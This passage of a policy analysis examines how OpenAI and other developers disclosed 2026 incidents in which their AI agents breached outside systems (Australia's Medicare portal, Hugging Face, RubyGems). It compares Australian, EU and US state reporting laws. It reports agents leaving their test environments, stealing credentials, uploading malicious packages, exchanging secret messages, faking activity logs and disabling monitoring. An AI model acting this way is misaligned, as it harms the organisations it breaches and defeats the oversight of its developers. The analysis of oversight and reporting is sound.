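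Kwon's account plausibly explains why OpenAI used that inbox, since security researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's website normally write to the address its owner provides for that purpose. It doesn't explain why OpenAI took a month to write. Kwon came closer to explaining that when he told the committee that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". If OpenAI held back until it knew more, it did what the American mine safety commissioners ruled out after the Sago explosion, when they held that a company can't wait until it has finished investigating to report.

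He told the committee that OpenAI had made, or was making, several changes:

- It will notify affected parties of a breach immediately and keep them updated.
- It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 to find other breaches.
- It will monitor new models more closely during training.
- It will intervene immediately if it finds that its agents are capable of unauthorised actions.

Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The head of safeguards at Anthropic, a rival developer, told the committee that the company would have reported any unauthorised access to Australian government sites "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no such access, so this commitment was untested.

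OpenAI's response resembles the contrition that Wu and Axelrod found effective at restoring cooperation, but apologizing is easy, so the company's later conduct is better evidence of contrition. Officials could start by asking OpenAI when it discovered the access to the sixth site and comparing that date with the date of its notice.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI failed to look, then reported late and to the wrong place. But it came forward when the government apparently had no idea of the breach, described what the agent had done, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. It doesn't seem to have lied about the breach or concealed it from the government permanently. If a regulator treated this as seriously as a cover-up, the next developer would have less reason to report a breach.

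### The calls for prosecution

Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Guardian reported that the company will not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

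Prosecutors would have had a difficult case because computer crimes usually require proof of what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says nobody directed its models to access the sites in this way. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to close this gap. He said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", Information Age reports.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". His objection holds for small fixed fines, which a large developer could treat as a business expense. But Australia had no fine for late AI incident reports, so large fines for this remain untested there. Personal liability can also discourage disclosure. In the New South Wales coal mines, managers who feared prosecution stopped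 talking openly to inspectors.

Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, thinks existing law covers more than the debate suggests. She told an online event that AI companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", and that existing cybersecurity rules are directly relevant to them. It is unclear whether any of those rules required OpenAI to report this breach.

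### What is law and what is still an idea

The government ordered a rapid review of the incident, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led with several other agencies. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, required them to consider reporting duties, whether existing penalties deter AI-driven incidents, and how agencies share information. Services Australia was one of these agencies, so it helped to review its own performance.

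On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It kept the report secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report makes clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Because only the recommendations are public, readers can't tell how the review reconciled that assessment with a breach the government learned about from an email.

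Acceptance also commits the government to less than it seems to, because the most striking recommendations only ask officials to consider something. Recommendation 3, for example, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Ministers went further than the recommendations on some points, and promised legislation. The measures were at different stages in early December:

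| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| Reporting a ransomware payment within 72 hours | In force since May 2025 |
| Notifying the government rapidly of AI incidents | Announced, with a bill due in 2027 |
| An AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Announced, with a bill due in 2027 |
| Security controls, risk management and independent testing of models | Announced, with a bill due in 2027 |
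| Legal protection for firms that disclose incidents and near misses | Officials to explore options |
| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation | Officials to consider |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | Officials to consider |

The only reporting duty in the table that was in force covers organisations that pay extortionists (Protiviti, 2026), so it would not have applied to OpenAI, which had paid nobody. The regulator was still only planned on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

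The "failure to prevent" offence would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm, but they would have to show what steps were reasonable, which could be hard when experts disagree about how to control AI agents. Michael Duffy, a law academic at Monash University, expects it to be difficult to prove fault and to work out whether a harm was foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

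In the same article, Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney predicts that civil penalties will be much more useful. Santow compares them to workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct can lead to a civil penalty and reckless conduct to a criminal charge. This resembles an enforcement pyramid, with prosecution near the top.

### How a minor breach cost so much trust

Before September, Australia relied mostly on goodwill in its dealings with OpenAI. The government wanted American AI companies to invest in the country, and OpenAI briefed officials privately about its plans. Officials depended on the company to tell them about anything important because they had no other reliable way to find out what its agents had done.

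The late report damaged OpenAI's relationship with the Australian government more than the intrusion could have. An agent that reads some program files on a statistics site does little harm, but a government that hears about it three months later has to wonder what else it hasn't been told. Albanese made a similar point when he said the incident was serious because "in other areas there might be more serious implications". The California DMV reasoned similarly about Cruise, whose omission from one account made officials doubt the rest.

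The loss of trust explains only part of the government's response. Labor had put AI safety into its National AI Plan in 2025 and was already developing national AI standards. In a JWS Research survey from August, before the public knew about the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% saw it as an opportunity. The offence also had a precedent in the "failure to prevent" offence for modern slavery, on which the government was consulting in August (Carolino, 2026, *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for 'failure to prevent' modern slavery*). The OpenAI case gave ministers a reason to speed up and toughen plans that partly existed already.

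A prompt phone call on 13 August would probably not have prevented a reporting law, but it might have allowed OpenAI to help shape that law as a company that had done the right thing, rather than as the main example of why the law was needed.

### Whether the response fits the failure

OpenAI paid no fine, but it faced public criticism, a parliamentary hearing and closer scrutiny of data centre projects, which The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes as affecting the industry generally. On an enforcement pyramid, this response falls between persuasion and a formal warning, which is about right for a first disclosure failure by a firm that came forward, caused little harm and broke no clear reporting rule.

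The proposed laws would apply to every developer, including any that would have reported within a day. Scholz warned that agencies often crack down on all firms after a disaster, which removes the good firms' reason to cooperate. That warning applies only partly here, because Australia had no sanctions between a phone call from the Prime Minister and a doubtful prosecution, and it needed new ones before it could treat good and bad firms differently.

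Albanese and three ministers made two complaints in their joint statement: "this incident was unacceptable, the disclosure was inadequate". The new measures do not address both equally well. A duty to notify the government rapidly, with civil penalties that rise with each day of delay, would address the late disclosure well. Security controls and independent testing would address the intrusion. Both sets of measures would be sensible even without the Medicare breach.

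The "failure to prevent" offence concerns only the intrusion, so a company could commit it even if it reported the incident within an hour. Since the harm in June was minor, the case for the offence depends on the harm a similar agent might do to a hospital or a power network. Parliament can reasonably worry about that, but the Medicare breach provides little evidence that criminal law would prevent such harm, and none that it would have led to an earlier report.

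Criminal prosecution could even delay the next report. If a developer thinks a breach has a 10% chance of coming to light, and would cost it $20 million if it did, it will report only if it expects reporting to cost less than $2 million. It may well expect to lose more than that if its own report could become the main evidence in a criminal trial.

Recommendation 4 could reduce this problem. Under it, the government would explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that firms give them about cyber attacks. Ministers said far more about penalties, but this protection may matter more to whether the government hears about the next breach. To avoid rewarding delay, parliament could limit it to firms that report truthfully and by the deadline, which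 would have given a firm in OpenAI's position a reason to write in August.

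## The European AI Office: the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents

Australia had no AI regulator when it learned that OpenAI's agent had been inside its Medicare portal, but the European Union had the AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to that office, and two incidents in 2026 suggest how OpenAI understood this duty. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July. Its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, in May, but OpenAI had filed no official report on that attack when outside researchers made its role public in September.

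### What OpenAI disclosed

| | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | 11 to 13 July | 11 May |
| Victim's first public notice | 16 July | 12 May |
| Who publicly linked it to OpenAI | OpenAI, on 21 July | Outside researchers, on 11 September |
| Time from the victim's notice to OpenAI's admission | 5 days | About 4 months |
| Official report to the AI Office | Yes | None by 18 September |

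Hugging Face had already reported the July intrusion to the police when it announced it, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on OpenAI's network on 19 July started an investigation that traced the intrusion to its own agents a day later. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

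OpenAI moved quickly once it knew, but it could have known sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that team had seen. Similarly, the paralegal who wrote Cruise's crash reports said he didn't know what many of his colleagues knew. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

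The public knew about the RubyGems attack from the start, but not its source. Kovacs (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and RubyGems had to suspend new registrations. The researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who had already exposed the agents' use of a German wiki, traced the packages to OpenAI. Many had "oai" in the package name, the author field or the email address, and the agents had fetched files much like those in the wiki episode.

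OpenAI confirmed the link the same day. It said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The researchers also reported attempts to steal access keys. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The tasks OpenAI assigned may well have been benign, but RubyGems still spent hours dealing with what its security team called a major malicious attack.

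### Whether OpenAI knew about RubyGems

According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found it and chose not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure to look, and the second would be concealment.

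Some evidence suggests that OpenAI missed the RubyGems attack because it did not look for it. OpenAI's August timeline of the Hugging Face incident dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May, 15 days after the RubyGems attack. If OpenAI had known about that attack, it might have avoided publishing a date that researchers could easily challenge. But the timeline covers only the events behind the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI may have left RubyGems out as a separate matter.

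Other evidence is less favorable to OpenAI. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its review had found a small number of other cases in which its models used exposed login details to enter accounts on other services. It said that none was as severe as the Hugging Face incident and that it would keep notifying the owners. It did not name RubyGems. The Medicare breach shows that OpenAI could know about an incident for weeks that summer without telling the victim.

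Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory reporting. OpenAI gave information to the authority that had a legal right to it and withheld it from the politicians who did not, which at least suggests that mandatory reporting is needed. But the refusal fits either of Willison's explanations, since a company that hadn't finished searching would also have been reluctant to say how many cases there were.

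Neither explanation has been established, but even the more charitable one reflects badly on OpenAI. The attack had shut down registrations at a well-known service, and many of the packages carried an abbreviation of OpenAI's name, so it should have been among the first things OpenAI's reviewers checked.

### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which covers the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers of such models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

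The duty to "keep track of" incidents includes looking for them. If the RubyGems attack was a serious incident, OpenAI may have breached the article under either explanation, by failing to track it or by failing to report it.

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
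- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. It also doesn't mention hacking. A developer whose agent breaks into another company therefore has to work out whether stolen credentials and compromised servers count as "serious harm to property", or whether taking private data broke the EU's data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

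The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is clearer. Independent experts drafted it with the Commission's support, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. The Code sets a deadline for the first report that depends on what the model helped to cause:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
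| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

After that, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report needs only basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the model involved and what the developer has done so far, and the analysis of causes can follow later. This removes the excuse of wanting to understand the event before reporting it, which the Sago mine's operator and OpenAI's Jason Kwon both gave in some form.

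The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report under the five-day deadline was due by 25 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the breach but doesn't give the date. If OpenAI learned of its role in the RubyGems attack only when the researchers published on 11 September, and if the attack counted as a serious breach, that report was due by 16 September. On 18 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received no official report.

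The deadline's starting point has the same weakness as the American 15-minute rule for mines, because a developer that reads its logs slowly gets more time to report. Only the duty to keep track of incidents limits this, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies how often a developer must search its logs.

### Whether OpenAI had to report either incident

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report even for the Hugging Face incident, the more serious of the two. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

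Part of the doubt concerns harm. Hugging Face contained the attack, nobody was hurt, and it is hard to describe the platform as critical infrastructure that was irreversibly disrupted. Fischer and Presta had similar doubts about California's law. The Code fills this gap by mentioning cyberattacks, but it is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines is evidence of undue delay under Article 55 and not an offence in itself. A court could also decide that the Code's drafters had no power to widen the Act's definition.

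The other doubt concerns Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. The RubyGems attack seems to have come from a training run. Read literally, the exemption could cover both incidents.

There are three replies to this:

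- Article 55 tells developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its use. That instruction would mean little if everything before release were exempt.
- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's first announcement distinguishes it from the "pre-release" model. If it was already on the EU market in July, the exemption would not cover tests of it.
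- An exemption for testing makes sense because a test affects only the people running it. Once an agent is inside another company's servers, that reason no longer applies.

The first reply is the best legal argument because it rests on the text. The third explains why the exemption is a bad rule for agents but doesn't change the wording of Article 2. Developers often switch off safeguards during tests to find out what a model can do, so an agent is likely to do the most damage during testing. If courts accept the exemption, the reporting duty won't cover the incidents that officials most need to hear about.

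The case for reporting the RubyGems incident is weaker. The data the agents collected was public, much of it apparently from British government websites, which are outside the EU. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the most damaging allegation, the attempted theft of keys. Yet hundreds of malicious packages and a forced suspension of registrations look like a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and under the Code a developer should report a serious cyberattack when it thinks its model was probably involved. Euractiv's article says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be, although its headline treats OpenAI's silence as a breach of the rules.

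OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the RubyGems incident or the wiki episode. Euractiv infers that the company interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. Kagan and Scholz used the term "political citizen" for a firm that holds a defensible view of an unclear rule, and a fine would be a poor first response to such a firm. The AI Office could instead publish its own interpretation of "serious incident", with RubyGems as a worked example, and then penalise developers that ignore it.

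### The AI Office's powers

The Act gives the Commission, which acts through the AI Office, five kinds of response. They form a fairly complete enforcement pyramid:

| Level | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request for information | 91 | Ask for documents and answers |
| Binding request for information | 91 | Demand them formally, under threat of a fine |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary, or appoint experts to do so |
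| Measures | 93 | Tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The difference between the first two levels probably comes from EU competition law, under which a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, and must answer a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 is stricter. It states that the developer "shall supply the information requested" and doesn't distinguish between types of request, so a developer that treats the AI Office's simple requests as optional is taking a risk.

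The Act lets officials hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before using any measure short of a fine. The measures between questions and fines are of limited use for disclosure failures, because Article 93 lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and EU representatives, but not with Article 55, which covers incident reporting. If a developer reports late, the Commission can question it and fine it, but has no clear power to order it to fix its reporting. The Commission may be able to get the same result by agreement, since a developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk and the Commission can make them binding. NHTSA's two years of oversight at Cruise would be a reasonable model for such commitments.

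The most severe sanctions are enough to worry any developer. The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million limit once turnover passes €500 million. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same two limits. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far more than the $2.1 million that Cruise paid in three fines. Withdrawing a model from the European market could cost even more.

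### What determines a fine

Article 101 allows a fine only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, a company can be punished for failing to look, even when nobody can prove what it knew. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting the amount, and keep the fine proportionate. The duration factor supports a penalty that grows while a report remains overdue.

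A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request faces the same 3% maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, whereas the maximum for a misleading answer in EU competition cases is 1%. The higher limit makes sense for AI because the AI Office has few other ways to find out what happened on a developer's servers. It also gives a company that has already kept quiet a reason to answer truthfully. If the AI Office asks OpenAI when its staff first connected the RubyGems attack to its agents, a false answer could bring as large a fine as the silence itself, and internal messages could reveal that the answer was false.

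The Commission must also take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. This credit is modest, and the Act doesn't specify its weight. Signing the Code also carries a legal risk for the developer, because a five-day deadline makes lateness easier to prove than the "undue delay" standard does.

Article 101 doesn't mention self-reporting. Article 99, which governs the fines that national authorities impose under other parts of the Act, lists as factors the company's cooperation and how the infringement came to light, in particular whether the company reported it. A maker of recruitment software that reports its own infringement can therefore cite Article 99 in its favour, while a frontier developer has to rely on the Commission's discretion.

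The duty to report incidents applied from August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine developers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission probably can't fine a developer for a failure that ended before that date. A report still overdue after that date is different because the failure continues. On that reasoning, OpenAI is less likely to be fined over Hugging Face than over RubyGems, even if its Hugging Face report was a few days late.

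### From the first requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office began at the base of the pyramid and, more than three months later, was still there.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | First requests for information go to providers of general-purpose models |
| September | The Commission urges developers to take incident reporting seriously, and later contacts OpenAI about RubyGems |
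| October | Public reports say it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| November | It asks both companies for additional information |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |
| 6 December | No formal proceedings have opened |

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the EU, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These may matter more to disclosure than the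 letters, because an engineer who knows about a concealed incident can now tell the regulator directly, which raises the probability of detection.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation. It is unclear whether the questions to them were a new round or part of the one that began in August.

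Anthropic was on the list because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The company announced this after OpenAI's disclosure, which is also when it found evidence of the breaches, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Meta reported something similar about its own models. OpenAI's disclosure may have led its competitors to search their records, much as a fine against one paper mill changed the behaviour of neighbouring mills, although Anthropic and Meta might have looked anyway after such a public attack.

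OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. This is how responsive regulation should work: the regulator asks more firmly when a voluntary answer falls short. By late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A complete count of incidents should include RubyGems and any that outsiders haven't found.

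Bloomberg's report of 4 December suggested that the next step was close. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that is the charge, the case will be about how the companies controlled their agents and will involve disclosure only indirectly.

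### The call for full enforcement

In an open letter to EU leaders, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures, which Uuk summarises as "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

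The letter is right that the higher levels have to be credible, as the US mine safety agency's unused power over repeat violators showed. The AI Office has never used anything above a request, so developers don't yet know whether it will. Evaluation is the natural next level if the written answers are inadequate, and the Act allows it for that reason. Market removal would be harder to justify against companies that have answered every request so far, unless an evaluation finds a danger they won't deal with.

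The letter also points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to check. This is the more valuable demand for incident disclosure. The RubyGems incident stayed hidden for four months because nobody outside OpenAI could see the company's logs. A larger fine would not have changed that, but a small team with the right to sample those logs might have found the incident sooner.

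### Whether reporting helped OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems attack, and so far the Hugging Face breach has brought it more official attention. Accounts of the October requests and the possible proceedings mention that breach, along with Anthropic's three organisations. The Commission has said only that it knows about the RubyGems attack and is in contact with the company.

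The report was not to blame for this. The Hugging Face breach was much more serious, and OpenAI had announced it publicly. If OpenAI had told the AI Office nothing, officials would have read about the breach in the press and asked the same questions, probably with less patience. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent in any case. Hugging Face had called the police and was reconstructing the attack, so secrecy would have depended on its investigators failing.

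The reporting law matters more for incidents like RubyGems, where the victim did not know who was responsible. Researchers made the connection largely because the packages resembled the wiki posts they had just studied. A developer that finds such an attack in its logs may think it has a good chance of never being caught.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion puts that risk of discovery at one in five. If the Commission would impose the maximum fine of €600 million for the incident and the failure to report it, the expected fine for hiding the incident is €120 million. The developer gains by reporting only if it expects a fine of less than €120 million, or 20% of the maximum, for a reported incident. Article 101 does not guarantee a reduction of that size. The expected cost of hiding falls if the developer's lawyers think the research exemption will protect it from any fine.

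A formal investigation can harm a company even if no fine follows. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in September, when investors had good reason to care about legal trouble. Anthropic's case is more awkward for the Commission because the public learned of its breaches from the company's own announcement. If Anthropic becomes one of the first two companies to face a formal case after searching its records and publishing what it found, while a developer that never searched faces nothing, other developers may conclude that searching is a mistake.

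The Commission still has reason to investigate, because a prompt report shouldn't excuse a developer that let its agents attack other companies. If it did, reporting would become an easy way to avoid responsibility. But the Commission can judge a company's disclosure separately from its failure to control its agents. If it fines either company for that failure, it could state in the decision what the fine would have been without the disclosure. It could also send OpenAI a binding request for the date on which anyone there first linked its agents to the RubyGems incident, and treat a failure to search more leniently than a decision to keep quiet.

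## California, New York and Illinois: capped fines and narrow definitions

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a disclosure failure. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, can seek at most $1 million per violation under its frontier AI law, SB 53. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

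In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53: developers choose and publish their own safety practices, officials check what they can, and legislators use the resulting evidence to write better laws later. Incident reports are a large part of that evidence, so the law does little to achieve its main purpose if hardly any incidents qualify.

### What developers must report

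Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act on it, such as the police, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Sending urgent warnings straight to the people who can help is sensible, but both deadlines start at discovery, so they share the weakness of Europe's.

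The part of the law that protects whistleblowers, Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the reporting duty uses nearly the same list:

- Somebody steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
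- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Fortune (2026) describes a catastrophic risk as an incident causing more than 50 deaths. The law also counts serious injuries towards the 50 and sets an alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can be a near miss. If an agent took over a hospital's computers and staff shut it out before any patient was harmed, the developer might have nothing to report.

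Legislators chose to narrow the law. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments that restricted some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although outside firms run some of the tests in which AI agents misbehave.

Incident reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, as set out in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Confidentiality should make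 developers more candid, but it also removes the outside check that caught Cruise.

The penalties are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
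- fails to report an incident
- fails to follow its own published safety framework

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only by suing. It applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under this section if they don't. The section has no provision on self-reporting or cooperation, though a judge might consider both when deciding how severe a violation was.

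### Why the Hugging Face incident didn't count

The law's first real test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The definition largely bears him out:

| Kind of critical safety incident | Hugging Face |
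|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights, causing harm | The harm came from agents attacking another company, not from anyone taking OpenAI's weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill rather than trying to provoke deception. According to KQED, the models were told to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

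The best answer under California's law is that cheating on an exam does not show that agents pose a materially higher risk of mass death. Someone who thinks the same agents could have attacked a power network would disagree, and the law contains no rule for settling the question.

METR published its findings on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke. In September the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the law as a whole, but it doesn't address the faked logs. Officials who decide in the first month that an incident isn't reportable should treat that decision as provisional, because the developer may still be finding out what its agents did.

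A later disclosure fits the fourth kind of incident better because it involved agents that OpenAI was using internally rather than testing. In early October, the company reported that these agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because reports to the state are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, had already said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

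State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an obvious interest in being proved right. His stronger point is that SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access, on OpenAI's terms. The investigators had to limit their work to 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An auditor with a legal right of access could have refused those limits.

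### New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cut the usual deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. The shorter deadline would have made no difference for the incidents of 2026. The Medicare breach, for example, fell far below the threshold in all three states, so OpenAI would not have had to report it to any of them under either deadline.

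New York does raise its penalties for repeat violations, allowing its attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The research on American air polluters favours this kind of escalation, but a frontier developer may go years without an incident that meets New York's definition, so the higher penalty may rarely apply.

New York will also have to decide when a violation counts as a second one. If the first counts only after every appeal has failed, developers will have the same reason to contest it that American mine operators had to contest serious citations.

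### Disclosures that no law clearly required

Because so few incidents meet the legal definitions, the public has learned about most of them from victims, researchers, reporters and the developers themselves, whose disclosure habits vary.

Google was among the slowest to disclose. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. It did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. When an outside lab runs the test, it may learn of an intrusion before the developer does, but SB 53 requires only the developer to report it. A better rule would have the lab tell both the developer and the state.

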